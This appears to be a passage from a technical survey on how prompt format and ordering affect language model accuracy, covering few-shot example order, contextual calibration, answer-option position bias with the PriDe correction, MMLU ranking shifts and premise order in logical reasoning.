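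The other experiment tested how well models find facts in long documents. Eliav generated descriptions of 8,780 invented places, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from its training. The documents presented the same facts in the four formats, at six nominal lengths from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of questions correctly in every format. Large differences appeared only in longer documents.

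| Correct answers | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 questions, each asked three times. Gemini's gaps of 5.0 and 6.7 points at the two longest lengths each amount to about one question and may be chance. Haiku's 48-point gap amounts to almost ten questions, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

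It is unclear why Haiku failed. Length does not explain the failure, because plain text was the shortest version, with about 94,000 tokens against 128,000 for the table. Lack of structure is not a good explanation either, since prose did as well as the table.

Eliav found that three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers with Markdown at the longest length were statements that it had insufficient information. Part of plain text's advantage came from the model declining to answer less frequently, rather than from it being better at finding the facts.

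For these newer models, choosing between Markdown and plain text usually matters little on tasks well within their abilities, but it can matter a great deal near their limits. There is still no format that is best for every model, and the best format for a single model can change with document length. Plain text was Sonnet 5's worst format at 256,000 tokens and its best at 512,000.

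## The order of the few-shot examples

In 2021, two research groups showed that reordering the few-shot examples in a prompt often changed the model's answer, even though order should not affect it because the examples provide the same evidence about the task. They also found that order alone could determine whether a classifier was accurate or close to guessing.

Zhao and colleagues drew ten random sets of four correctly labeled film reviews and tested each set in all 24 possible orders on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Order could matter as much as the choice of reviews, or even more.

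Order can matter even with only two examples. The model scored 88.5% when a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of an independent film, and 51.3% with the reviews in the opposite order.

Adding examples did not reliably help. Accuracy still varied widely between prompts with 16 examples, and one example could be worse than none. On a task that sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 topics, adding a single example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

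### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases, each of which pushes the model towards certain answers whatever the question is.

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to repeat answers that are frequent in the prompt. In one test, GPT-3 2.7B was given four completed statements and had to complete another, such as "Obama was born in". It repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, though this was correct only 24.7% of the time. When the prompt had only one example, the model often repeated that example's label, which explains why one example can be worse than none.

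Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one came last, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so recency outweighed the majority. In the test with factual statements, the model gave the first and second examples' answers about 8 percentage points too often, and the third and fourth examples' answers 14 and 16 points too often.

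Common token bias is a model's tendency to give answers that are common in its training text. The 14 encyclopaedia topics were equally frequent in the test data, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". With no examples in the prompt, how often the model chose a topic correlated with how often the topic's name appears on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67.

Of these, only recency bias depends directly on order. The others help to explain why the choice of examples and the names of the labels matter. But the biases can combine, so a positive review at the end should do much more harm in a prompt that already favours "Positive" than in one that otherwise favours "Negative".

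The order of the examples usually shifted all the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, including many negative ones, but it still gave positive reviews higher probabilities than negative ones. Most of its errors came from the threshold for "Positive", and raising that from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%.

### Contextual calibration

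Finding the right threshold normally takes labelled data, and people often use few-shot prompts because they have little of it. Zhao and colleagues instead measured the bias with an input that has no content, a method later researchers have refined. They took the film prompt with "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film" as examples and entered "N/A" as the new review. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%.

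A standard way to correct a classifier's probabilities is

$$\hat q=\operatorname{softmax}(W\hat p+b),$$

where $\hat p$ lists the model's probabilities for the labels, rescaled to add up to 1. The softmax function turns the corrected scores back into probabilities without changing their ranking. Developers normally learn $W$ and $b$ from labelled data. Contextual calibration instead sets them from the probabilities for the content-free input, $\hat p_{\text{cf}}$:

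$$W=\operatorname{diag}(\hat p_{\text{cf}})^{-1},\qquad b=0.$$

This means dividing each label's probability by the probability that the same label received for "N/A". Both labels then score exactly 1 for "N/A" itself, so the correction has removed the preference. Suppose that a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative":

$$\text{Positive: }\frac{0.600}{0.618}\approx0.97,\qquad \text{Negative: }\frac{0.400}{0.382}\approx1.05.$$

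The calibrated answer is "Negative". The model gave "Positive" a slightly lower probability with this review than with no review, so the 60% reflected the prompt rather than the review. With this prompt, the calibrated answer is "Positive" only if that label's original probability is above 61.8%.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word. Random keystrokes worked about as well. In a test on film reviews, one such string raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.3%, compared with 79.0% for the average of the three inputs. The word "the" raised it only to 69.1%. The correction requires the label probabilities and a few extra model calls, which the tester must repeat for every new order or format because each produces a different bias.

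The table shows average accuracy with four examples, plus or minus the standard deviation over five random sets of examples. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (175B).

| Task | Model | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-3 2.7B | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 |
| Film reviews | GPT-3 175B | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| News topics | GPT-3 2.7B | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 71.1 ± 8.5 |
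| News topics | GPT-3 175B | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| Question types | GPT-3 2.7B | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 38.6 ± 13.2 |
| Question types | GPT-3 175B | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |

Calibration raised average accuracy in every row, but it greatly reduced the standard deviation only for the larger model. For the smaller model, the standard deviation fell on one task and rose on the other two.

The detailed results include a larger gain than the 30-point maximum given in the abstract. On the 14 encyclopaedia topics, calibration raised GPT-3 175B's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% with no examples in the prompt. Example order can't have affected these results, so the method must also correct for other biases, such as a preference for common label names.

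The standard deviations in the table don't isolate the effect of order, because each set of examples appeared in only one arbitrary order. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) varied only the order, testing calibration on GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, with every order of two examples. Accuracy was much higher after calibration, but it still varied widely between orders.

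### A good order for one model may be a bad one for another

Lu and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four film reviews, two positive and two negative, on models from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. With its best orders, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 exceeded 90%, comparable to models trained on more than 60,000 labelled reviews.

No single order worked well across models. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% on the version about half that size. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings. The correlation between GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B was 0.05, so knowing the best order for one was almost no help in choosing an order for the other.

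They then compared only the six possible patterns of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, regardless of which review stood where. These rankings did not carry over between models either. If recency bias worked the same way in every model, patterns that end in two identical labels would be consistently worse than more mixed ones. Recency bias may explain many of a particular model's failures, but it does not provide a general rule for ordering examples.

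With most of the bad orders, the model gave far too many inputs the same label, which fits the shifts that Zhao and colleagues described. The orders that cause this shift differ between models.

Larger models were less sensitive to order, but only on some tasks. The next table gives average accuracy and standard deviation over several sets of examples and many orders. The second task is to classify a sentence as subjective or objective, and the third is to decide whether a text makes a statement true, false or neither.

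| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | True, false or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 | 50.4 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 | 75.1 ± 5.1 |

The 175B model's scores varied very little with example order on film reviews, but much more on the other tasks. The smaller model's scores varied less than the larger one's on those other tasks, which isn't a sign of robustness because the small model had learned almost nothing from the examples in any order. Its scores were close to those it would get by always giving the most common label, 50.0% on the second task and 51.8% on the third. The standard deviations for the 175B model are rough estimates, because cost limited Lu and colleagues to two sets of examples in 12 orders each.

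### Choosing an order without labelled data

With enough labelled questions, a developer can simply test several orders and keep the best. Lu and colleagues looked for a method that needs only the four examples already in the prompt. They had the model write its own test inputs, which they call a probing set:

1. Put the examples into each of the 24 orders and let the model continue the text. Since the prompt is a list of reviews with labels, the continuation tends to be another review with a label.
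2. Collect the invented reviews from all the orders and discard their labels, which may be wrong.
3. Have the model classify the whole collection under each order.
4. Score each order by the entropy of the predictions, and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread. Lu and colleagues used it in two ways. Global entropy, or GlobalE, measures whether an order leads the model to use all the labels. If $p_m^v$ is the share of the probing set that gets label $v$ under order $m$, then

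$$\text{GlobalE}_m=-\sum_v p_m^v\ln p_m^v.$$

An order that leads to equal numbers of positive and negative labels scores 0.69, the maximum for two labels. If 90% of the labels are positive, the score is 0.33.

Local entropy, or LocalE, measures the model's uncertainty about each input. With $p_{i,m}^v$ as the probability of label $v$ for input $i$, and $|D|$ as the number of inputs,

$$\text{LocalE}_m=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i\sum_v p_{i,m}^v\ln p_{i,m}^v.$$

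An order scores 0.06 if the model is 99% sure of every label, and 0.61 if the model is always 70% sure. Lu and colleagues prefer the higher score because a model that is extremely confident about every input is probably not distinguishing well between inputs.

Neither score measures whether the predicted labels are correct, so a model that assigned labels at random could get a perfect GlobalE. The method works only because bad orders usually cause lopsided or overconfident predictions. GlobalE also seems best suited to tasks whose labels are about equally common. A good order for a spam filter could look lopsided because most messages are not spam.

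Across models and 11 classification tasks, GlobalE improved accuracy by 13% on average and LocalE by 9.6%. These are relative gains, so a 13% gain would take a model from 60% to about 68%. For the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2, GlobalE raised accuracy on film reviews from 74.5% to 84.8%, while the four orders that did best on the real test questions averaged 88.9%. Holding two of the four examples out of the prompt to test orders gave only 75.1%. For GPT-3 175B, GlobalE made no difference on film reviews, where there was little left to gain, but it added almost 5 points on the task with the labels true, false and neither.

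Newer models seem to benefit less. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, tested both scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four examples and five classification tasks. Average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.6 points compared with the original order. The replication is imperfect because Batorski and Swoboda describe both scores as favouring confident predictions, whereas Lu and colleagues favour uncertain ones. Trying random orders on labelled questions raised accuracy by about 2.5 points with both models.

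*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that entropy scores are undefined for open-ended answers, which have no fixed list of labels, so they can't be used to choose an order for those tasks. The number of possible orders also rises from 24 with four examples to 40,320 with eight, so a developer with a longer prompt can test only a small sample.

### Reordering examples compared with replacing them

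Developers often take more care over which examples to include than over their order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether this makes sense for newer models. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and arranged every set in ten ways, which gave a grid of 100 prompts. They measured accuracy on 500 test questions and computed two standard deviations:

$$\text{order}=\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\operatorname{std}_j(a_{ij}),\qquad \text{selection}=\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\operatorname{std}_i(a_{ij}),$$

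where $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in arrangement $j$. To make arrangements comparable between sets, they first sorted each set by label and alphabet, then applied the same ten shuffles to all of them.

| Standard deviation, in points | New order | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |
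| Average over all 15 models | 1.97 | 2.25 |

On average, replacing all the examples changed accuracy only about 14% more than shuffling them did. The difference was about 9% on classification tasks and 46% on mathematics problems, where the content of a worked solution may matter more. Li and colleagues' abstract mentions GPT-5, but they tested only the small version, GPT-5-nano, so the results may not hold for the full model.

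Both effects are much smaller than those reported in 2021. They also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Shuffling the examples changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 1 point on news topics and by 8.8 points on the 14 encyclopaedia topics.

Even a 2-point standard deviation may overstate how much order affects accuracy, because some of the variation may be due to chance. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points across runs. Li and colleagues don't report how much scores vary when a model receives the same prompt twice.

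A second experiment provides stronger evidence that some orders really are better than others. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on 1,000 labelled questions, picked the best and tested it on 500 new questions. If the differences were due to chance, the chosen order would do no better than average on the new questions.

| Accuracy on new questions | Average order | Chosen order | Best order in hindsight |
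|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, encyclopaedia topics | 77.4% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 58.9% | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 7B, encyclopaedia topics | 84.7% | 83.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, encyclopaedia topics | 32.6% | 63.7% | 64.3% |

The chosen order usually did better than average, most often by a few points. Llama's 31-point gain is an exception, and Gemma would have done slightly better with an average order. Li and colleagues report that testing 16 to 32 orders is enough to reach 98% of the best possible accuracy on classification tasks. In the first row of the table, an average order already reaches 97% of the best accuracy, so the 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds. They also found that about 250 labelled questions were enough to choose an order.

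Orders chosen for one set of mathematics problems did no better than average on another. This is less informative than the failure to transfer between models, because the two sets of problems had different examples. Li and colleagues applied the same shuffling of an alphabetical list to the new examples, and there is little reason to expect that to help.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Newer models accept much longer prompts, so developers can include hundreds or thousands of examples. In classification tasks, randomly reordering the examples has less effect when there are more of them. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling ten.

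Sorting the examples by category is still risky. Bertsch and colleagues had a version of Llama 2 classify user requests into 151 categories, with 1,169 examples in the prompt. Sorting the examples lowered accuracy by 25.7 points compared with a random order. Someone who pastes in a spreadsheet sorted by category could make this mistake without noticing, and shuffling the rows first would avoid it.

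Order may affect examples with worked reasoning differently. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, argue that such examples work best when each leads smoothly to the next, as in a textbook. They used another model to convert each example into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that a sequence of examples traces a path. An order is smoother when this path has fewer sharp turns. With 16 geometry examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% in a smooth order, 76.0% in the original order and 72.7% in an abrupt one. Order can therefore still change a strong recent model's score by almost 8 points, though the two orders compared were designed to be good and bad.

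Chung and colleagues also report that order matters more as the number of worked examples grows, but their evidence is mixed. The standard deviation for Qwen2.5-14B over five random orders of geometry examples rose from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.6 with 90. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, it barely changed, from 0.9 points with 16 examples to 0.8 with 128. GPT-5.2's gap between smooth and abrupt orders on geometry shrank from 7.7 points with 16 examples to 0.6 with 128.

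### Prompts without examples

Leaving out the examples avoids the ordering problem and is now often a reasonable choice. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared prompts with and without worked examples on two sets of mathematics problems. Stronger recent models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models, usually did as well or better without the examples, while older models such as Llama 2 7B still benefited from them.

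Earlier comparisons overstated how much examples help. A common scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer, and it often missed correct answers that the model had put in a box, as the prompt requested. Examples led models to write answers in a form the program could read. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, most of the examples' advantage disappeared. They also replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", and in most cases accuracy hardly fell. A model that uses the examples so little should not depend much on their order either.

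These results concern mathematics, where a correct answer is easy to specify. Developers are still commonly advised to include examples in prompts they plan to reuse, since examples can show the desired style and layout. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends a few varied examples as a reliable way to control format, tone and structure. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends including examples in every prompt and trying different orders for the parts of a prompt. Neither guide reports how many developers follow this advice, so it is hard to estimate how many prompts the problem still affects. Developers who do use examples can check whether their order matters with a few hundred labelled questions.

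## The order of answer options and premises

A prompt without solved examples can still contain parts in an arbitrary order, such as the answer options in a multiple-choice question or the premises of a reasoning problem, which are the facts and rules from which the answer follows.

Four answer options have 24 possible orders. Testers usually leave the letters A to D in place and move the contents, so the correct answer might go from A to C. Reordering doesn't change the question or the choices, so a model that knows the fact should choose the same content wherever it appears. The exception is options that refer to other options, such as "Both A and B", which careful testers rewrite or exclude.

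*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of a model failing this test. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked four times which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, with heat under a different letter each time. The model always answered A, so it was right only once. When heat was under B, C or D, heat received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option under A received the rest. Heat was a close second in two of these orders, so even a modest preference for A could have decided the answer.

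### The best and worst order for each question

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. They used the answer key to find the option orders that gave the best and worst results on each question.

| Benchmark (number of options) | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, original order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
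|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (5) | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| Logical deduction (3) | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Abstract algebra (4) | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |
| School chemistry (4) | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law (4) | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |

These ranges use the worst and best order for each question, so they are much wider than the change a tester would see after reshuffling the whole test once. The gap between worst and best is the share of questions the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. For GPT-4 on logical deduction, this was about one question in eight, even though the model was 92% accurate.

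Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that option order affects the answer when a model is uncertain between two or three options and its preference for certain positions decides the choice. One question that was sensitive to order in both models was about what most items in shops are, even when on sale, and its options included both "overpriced" and "expensive". For over 94% of the sensitive questions, the models also answered that more than one option could well be right. But without the same figure for the other questions, this is weak evidence that the models were unusually uncertain about the sensitive ones.

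A majority vote over ten random orders raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 1 to 8 points and GPT-4's by at most 2. Asking for an explanation before the answer lowered InstructGPT's accuracy on all five benchmarks and had mixed effects on GPT-4.

### Preference for a letter or for a position

A model that answers A too often may be biased toward the letter A or toward whichever option comes first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate these biases in 20 models, including Llama, Falcon and GPT-3.5.

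They first tested how strong the combined preference could be by moving every correct answer on MMLU to the same option. With the answers at A, the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter Llama rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and with them at D it fell to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 did best with the answers at C (74.2%) and worst with them at D (60.9%).

To measure the preference on an ordinary test, they computed a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. They then made two changes to the prompt:

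- **Shuffling the letters.** The options might carry the letters B, D, A and C from top to bottom, in a different order for each question. A preference for the first position would then no longer favour any particular letter. GPT-3.5's deviation between letters on MMLU hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points, which points to a preference for letters.
- **Removing the letters.** The model had to choose the text of an option, so only a preference for positions could remain. GPT-3.5's deviation fell to 1.0.

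Zheng and colleagues conclude that letters are the main cause and that position preferences are weaker and less regular. Their results for the other models are less clear-cut: removing the letters lowered the average deviation on MMLU from about 12 points to 6, but raised that of Llama 2 13B from 7.5 to 9.6. For the open models, removing the letters also meant scoring the probability of a whole option instead of a letter, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the letters.

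Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling of letters and options on 11 models and found the test inconclusive. The deviation rose by 15 points for one Llama 2 model and fell by 9 for another, so letter preference is a good explanation for some of these models but not all.

### Correcting the preference with PriDe

Averaging a model's answers over several orders cancels much of its preference, but it multiplies the cost. Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper method, PriDe, which measures the preference on a few questions and removes it from the rest. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior preference for that letter times the model's belief in the content beside it:

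$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i\mid q,I)\;\propto\;P_{\text{prior}}(d_i\mid q)\;P_{\text{belief}}(o_{I(i)}\mid q).$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th letter, $q$ is the question, and $o_{I(i)}$ is the content that order $I$ places beside that letter. The prior covers preferences for both letters and positions, since A always comes first in an ordinary prompt. The method has four steps:

1. Pick a small random sample of questions, such as 5% of the test. Show each one in $n$ rotated orders, where $n$ is the number of options, so that every content appears once beside every letter.
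2. For each sampled question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the $n$ orders, and convert the averages back into probabilities:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i\mid q)=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac1n\sum_I\ln P_{\text{observed}}(d_i\mid q,I)\right).$$

3. Average these priors over the sampled questions.
4. Run every remaining question once, in its original order. Divide each letter's probability by its prior and choose the letter with the highest result.

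None of the steps requires an answer key. The second step works because every letter has appeared beside the same set of contents, so the contents add the same amount to each letter's average and any remaining difference comes from the prior.

For example, suppose that a question with two options asks for the capital of Australia.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra at A, Sydney at B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
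| Sydney at A, Canberra at B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of the two rows | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Prior, after rescaling to add up to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The geometric mean is what results from averaging logarithms and converting back. If other sampled questions give a similar prior, the tester can apply it to a new question on which the model gives A 60% and B 40%:

$$\text{A: }\frac{0.60}{0.75}=0.80,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{0.40}{0.25}=1.60.$$

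The corrected answer is B, because the model's 60% for A is below its average for that option. Contextual calibration, described above for few-shot prompts, uses the same division but estimates the bias from an input without content, while PriDe estimates it from real questions.

With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe requires 15% more model calls than an ordinary test. On ARC-Challenge, it lowered the deviation between letters by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Running every question in all four rotations lowered the deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, but required four times as many calls as an ordinary test.

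PriDe can't correct a preference that changes from question to question, because it uses the same average prior for all the remaining questions. It can also make a fairly balanced model worse. Llama 2 70B's deviation on MMLU rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points after the correction. The method requires probabilities, which Zheng and colleagues had to estimate for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers per prompt.

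### MMLU scores and leaderboard ranks

*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) tested ten open models on MMLU after randomly shuffling the answer options, and did this twice. Random shuffling is closer to a normal benchmark than putting every correct answer at A or searching for the worst order. For each shuffle, the paper counted the questions that a model answered correctly in both the original and the shuffled version, then averaged the two results.

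This score can't exceed the original accuracy, and it is lower even if shuffling doesn't reduce accuracy on average. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, with no preference for any letter. If its accuracy on four-option questions is $a$, it should answer a share $(5a-1)/4$ of them correctly both times. The last column below gives this share for five of the models.

| Model (all instruction-tuned) | Original accuracy | Right in both versions | Expected from guessing |
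|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.3% | 46.5% | 49.1% |
| Falcon 40B | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |

Guessing alone could account for roughly three quarters or more of the fall in accuracy for each of the ten models. The results therefore show that many correct answers don't reflect secure knowledge, but they don't show that the original order inflated the models' accuracy. The ranking stayed the same, except that two versions of Mixtral with almost the same score swapped places.

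Gupta and colleagues point out that shuffling answer options may not be entirely neutral. Options in MMLU usually follow a logical order, such as numbers from low to high, and researchers on test design recommend this because a random order can hinder weaker students.

Alzahrani and colleagues found larger changes in rank. They checked three MMLU subjects by hand to make sure that no option referred to another, shuffled the options and tested 11 models. Five models changed rank, but the top two kept their places. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth as its accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%, while the chat version of Llama 2 13B rose from ninth to fifth.

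However, the three subjects contain only about 300 questions, and most of the models scored between 29% and 42% on them. A score near 40% on 300 questions has a standard error of almost 3 points, so small differences between models could easily reverse. The often-quoted shift of "up to 8 positions" comes from a wider set of changes to the full test, including new option symbols and a different scoring method.

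On the full test, Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 66.4% when every correct answer was placed at A and 23.4% when every correct answer was placed at D. The average over the four placements was 39.1%, close to the original 41.8%. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that some models avoided D, but that their ordinary scores were very close to the average over all four placements. When correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model's letter preferences can decide many individual answers but largely cancel out in its overall score.

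### The order of premises

Reordering the premises of a reasoning problem doesn't change what follows from them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used artificial logic problems to test how premise order affects models' answers. Each problem had facts such as "Alice is kone", rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and a conclusion that followed from them, which the model had to prove. A proof counted as correct only if every step was valid.

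They reordered the rules and compared each order with the order in which a proof uses them. Their measure was Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs of rules in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means the rules appear in proof order, −1 means they appear in exact reverse order, and 0 means their order has no overall relation to proof order. The table gives the share of correct proofs for problems that required 12 rules and had no irrelevant ones.

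| Model | Proof order (1) | Mixed order (0) | Reverse order (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Every model did best when the premises followed the order of the proof, but other orders affected the models differently. GPT-4 Turbo did worst when the order was only partly disturbed, scoring 76.0% at $\tau=0.5$, while PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved towards the reverse. The effect of order grew with the number of rules, and irrelevant rules also increased it.

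The errors suggest that order mattered because the models tended to apply the rules in the order listed and often invented a missing fact when the next rule didn't apply yet. This error invalidated 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs when the rules were in proof order and 30.0% when they were in reverse order. The position of the relevant rules in the prompt made little difference. With eight relevant rules in proof order and ten irrelevant ones, PaLM 2-L scored 67–68% whether the relevant rules came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

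Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These falls probably overstate the effect of a random reordering, because the researchers used a program that searched for orders on which a model failed.

Some of the rewritten problems are also awkward to read. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The text mentions only afterwards that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The correct answer is 240 bills, but all four models got it wrong. In the reply that Chen and colleagues print, the model subtracted the lost bills at the end and answered 290, a mistake that a hurried person could easily make too.

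Reordering a problem's premises preserves its meaning as defined at the start, since the information and the answer stay the same, but it can make the problem harder to work through. When the premises follow the order of the proof, a reader can draw each conclusion on the way down the page, while in a mixed order the reader has to search for the next usable rule. Moving the correct option from A to C adds no comparable work for someone who knows the answer.

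Psychologists have found order effects in people too. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer premises from which they can draw a conclusion immediately. In another study they cite, order affected a harder form of inference, from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P", but not the simple form used in their own logic problems. They conclude that models are much more sensitive to order than people are. But that study varied whether the rule or the fact came first, not the order of a dozen rules, and Chen and colleagues didn't test people on their own problems. Some of the models' drop in accuracy could therefore come from extra difficulty that people would also face. Inventing a fact is still an error in any order, and a more careful reasoner would keep searching the premises instead.

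### Reasoning models and other newer systems

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they could compare all the options or rearrange the premises first. The evidence that this reduces sensitivity to option order is mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found less bias in larger models, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced it in almost all of them. Adding solved examples without reasoning increased the bias in some, including DeepSeek-V3.2.

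Answer order still affected scores on harder questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer shifted scores by more than 5 points in most cases, a difference of about ten questions.

Reasoning may help less when there is no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to make economic choices. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in three and reversed in the fourth. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models used as judges favoured the last option, but much less on factual questions than on questions of human preference. Both results fit Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's idea that position matters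 most when the options are hard to choose between.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared seven kinds of edit on four model families and found that option order had by far the largest effect. On factual questions, the most common answer accounted for only 48.5% of a model's answers across different orders, compared with 93.8% across paraphrases. This result needs caution because Kamal and colleagues don't explain whether they matched the letters to the reordered contents before comparing answers. If they didn't, a model that always chose the correct content would look inconsistent.

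The clearest recent result on premise order shows a much smaller effect than the 2024 results did. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used problems about which objects are in front of or behind others. Reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording them as well, for instance from "in front of" to the equivalent "behind", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

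These problems differ from Chen and colleagues' logic proofs, so the figures don't measure how much the effect has shrunk. A model's average accuracy can also stay stable while its individual answers change. When the same researchers added irrelevant premises, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, leaving its accuracy almost unchanged.

Reordering the premises can help one model and harm another. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), models had to work out what followed from a set of witness statements. The score was a correlation between the models' answers and the correct ones, multiplied by 100. Shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's score by 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16. In one example, GPT-4o worked from top to bottom in both versions, and the shuffled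 order happened to lead it to the right answer.

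## Reworded instructions and questions

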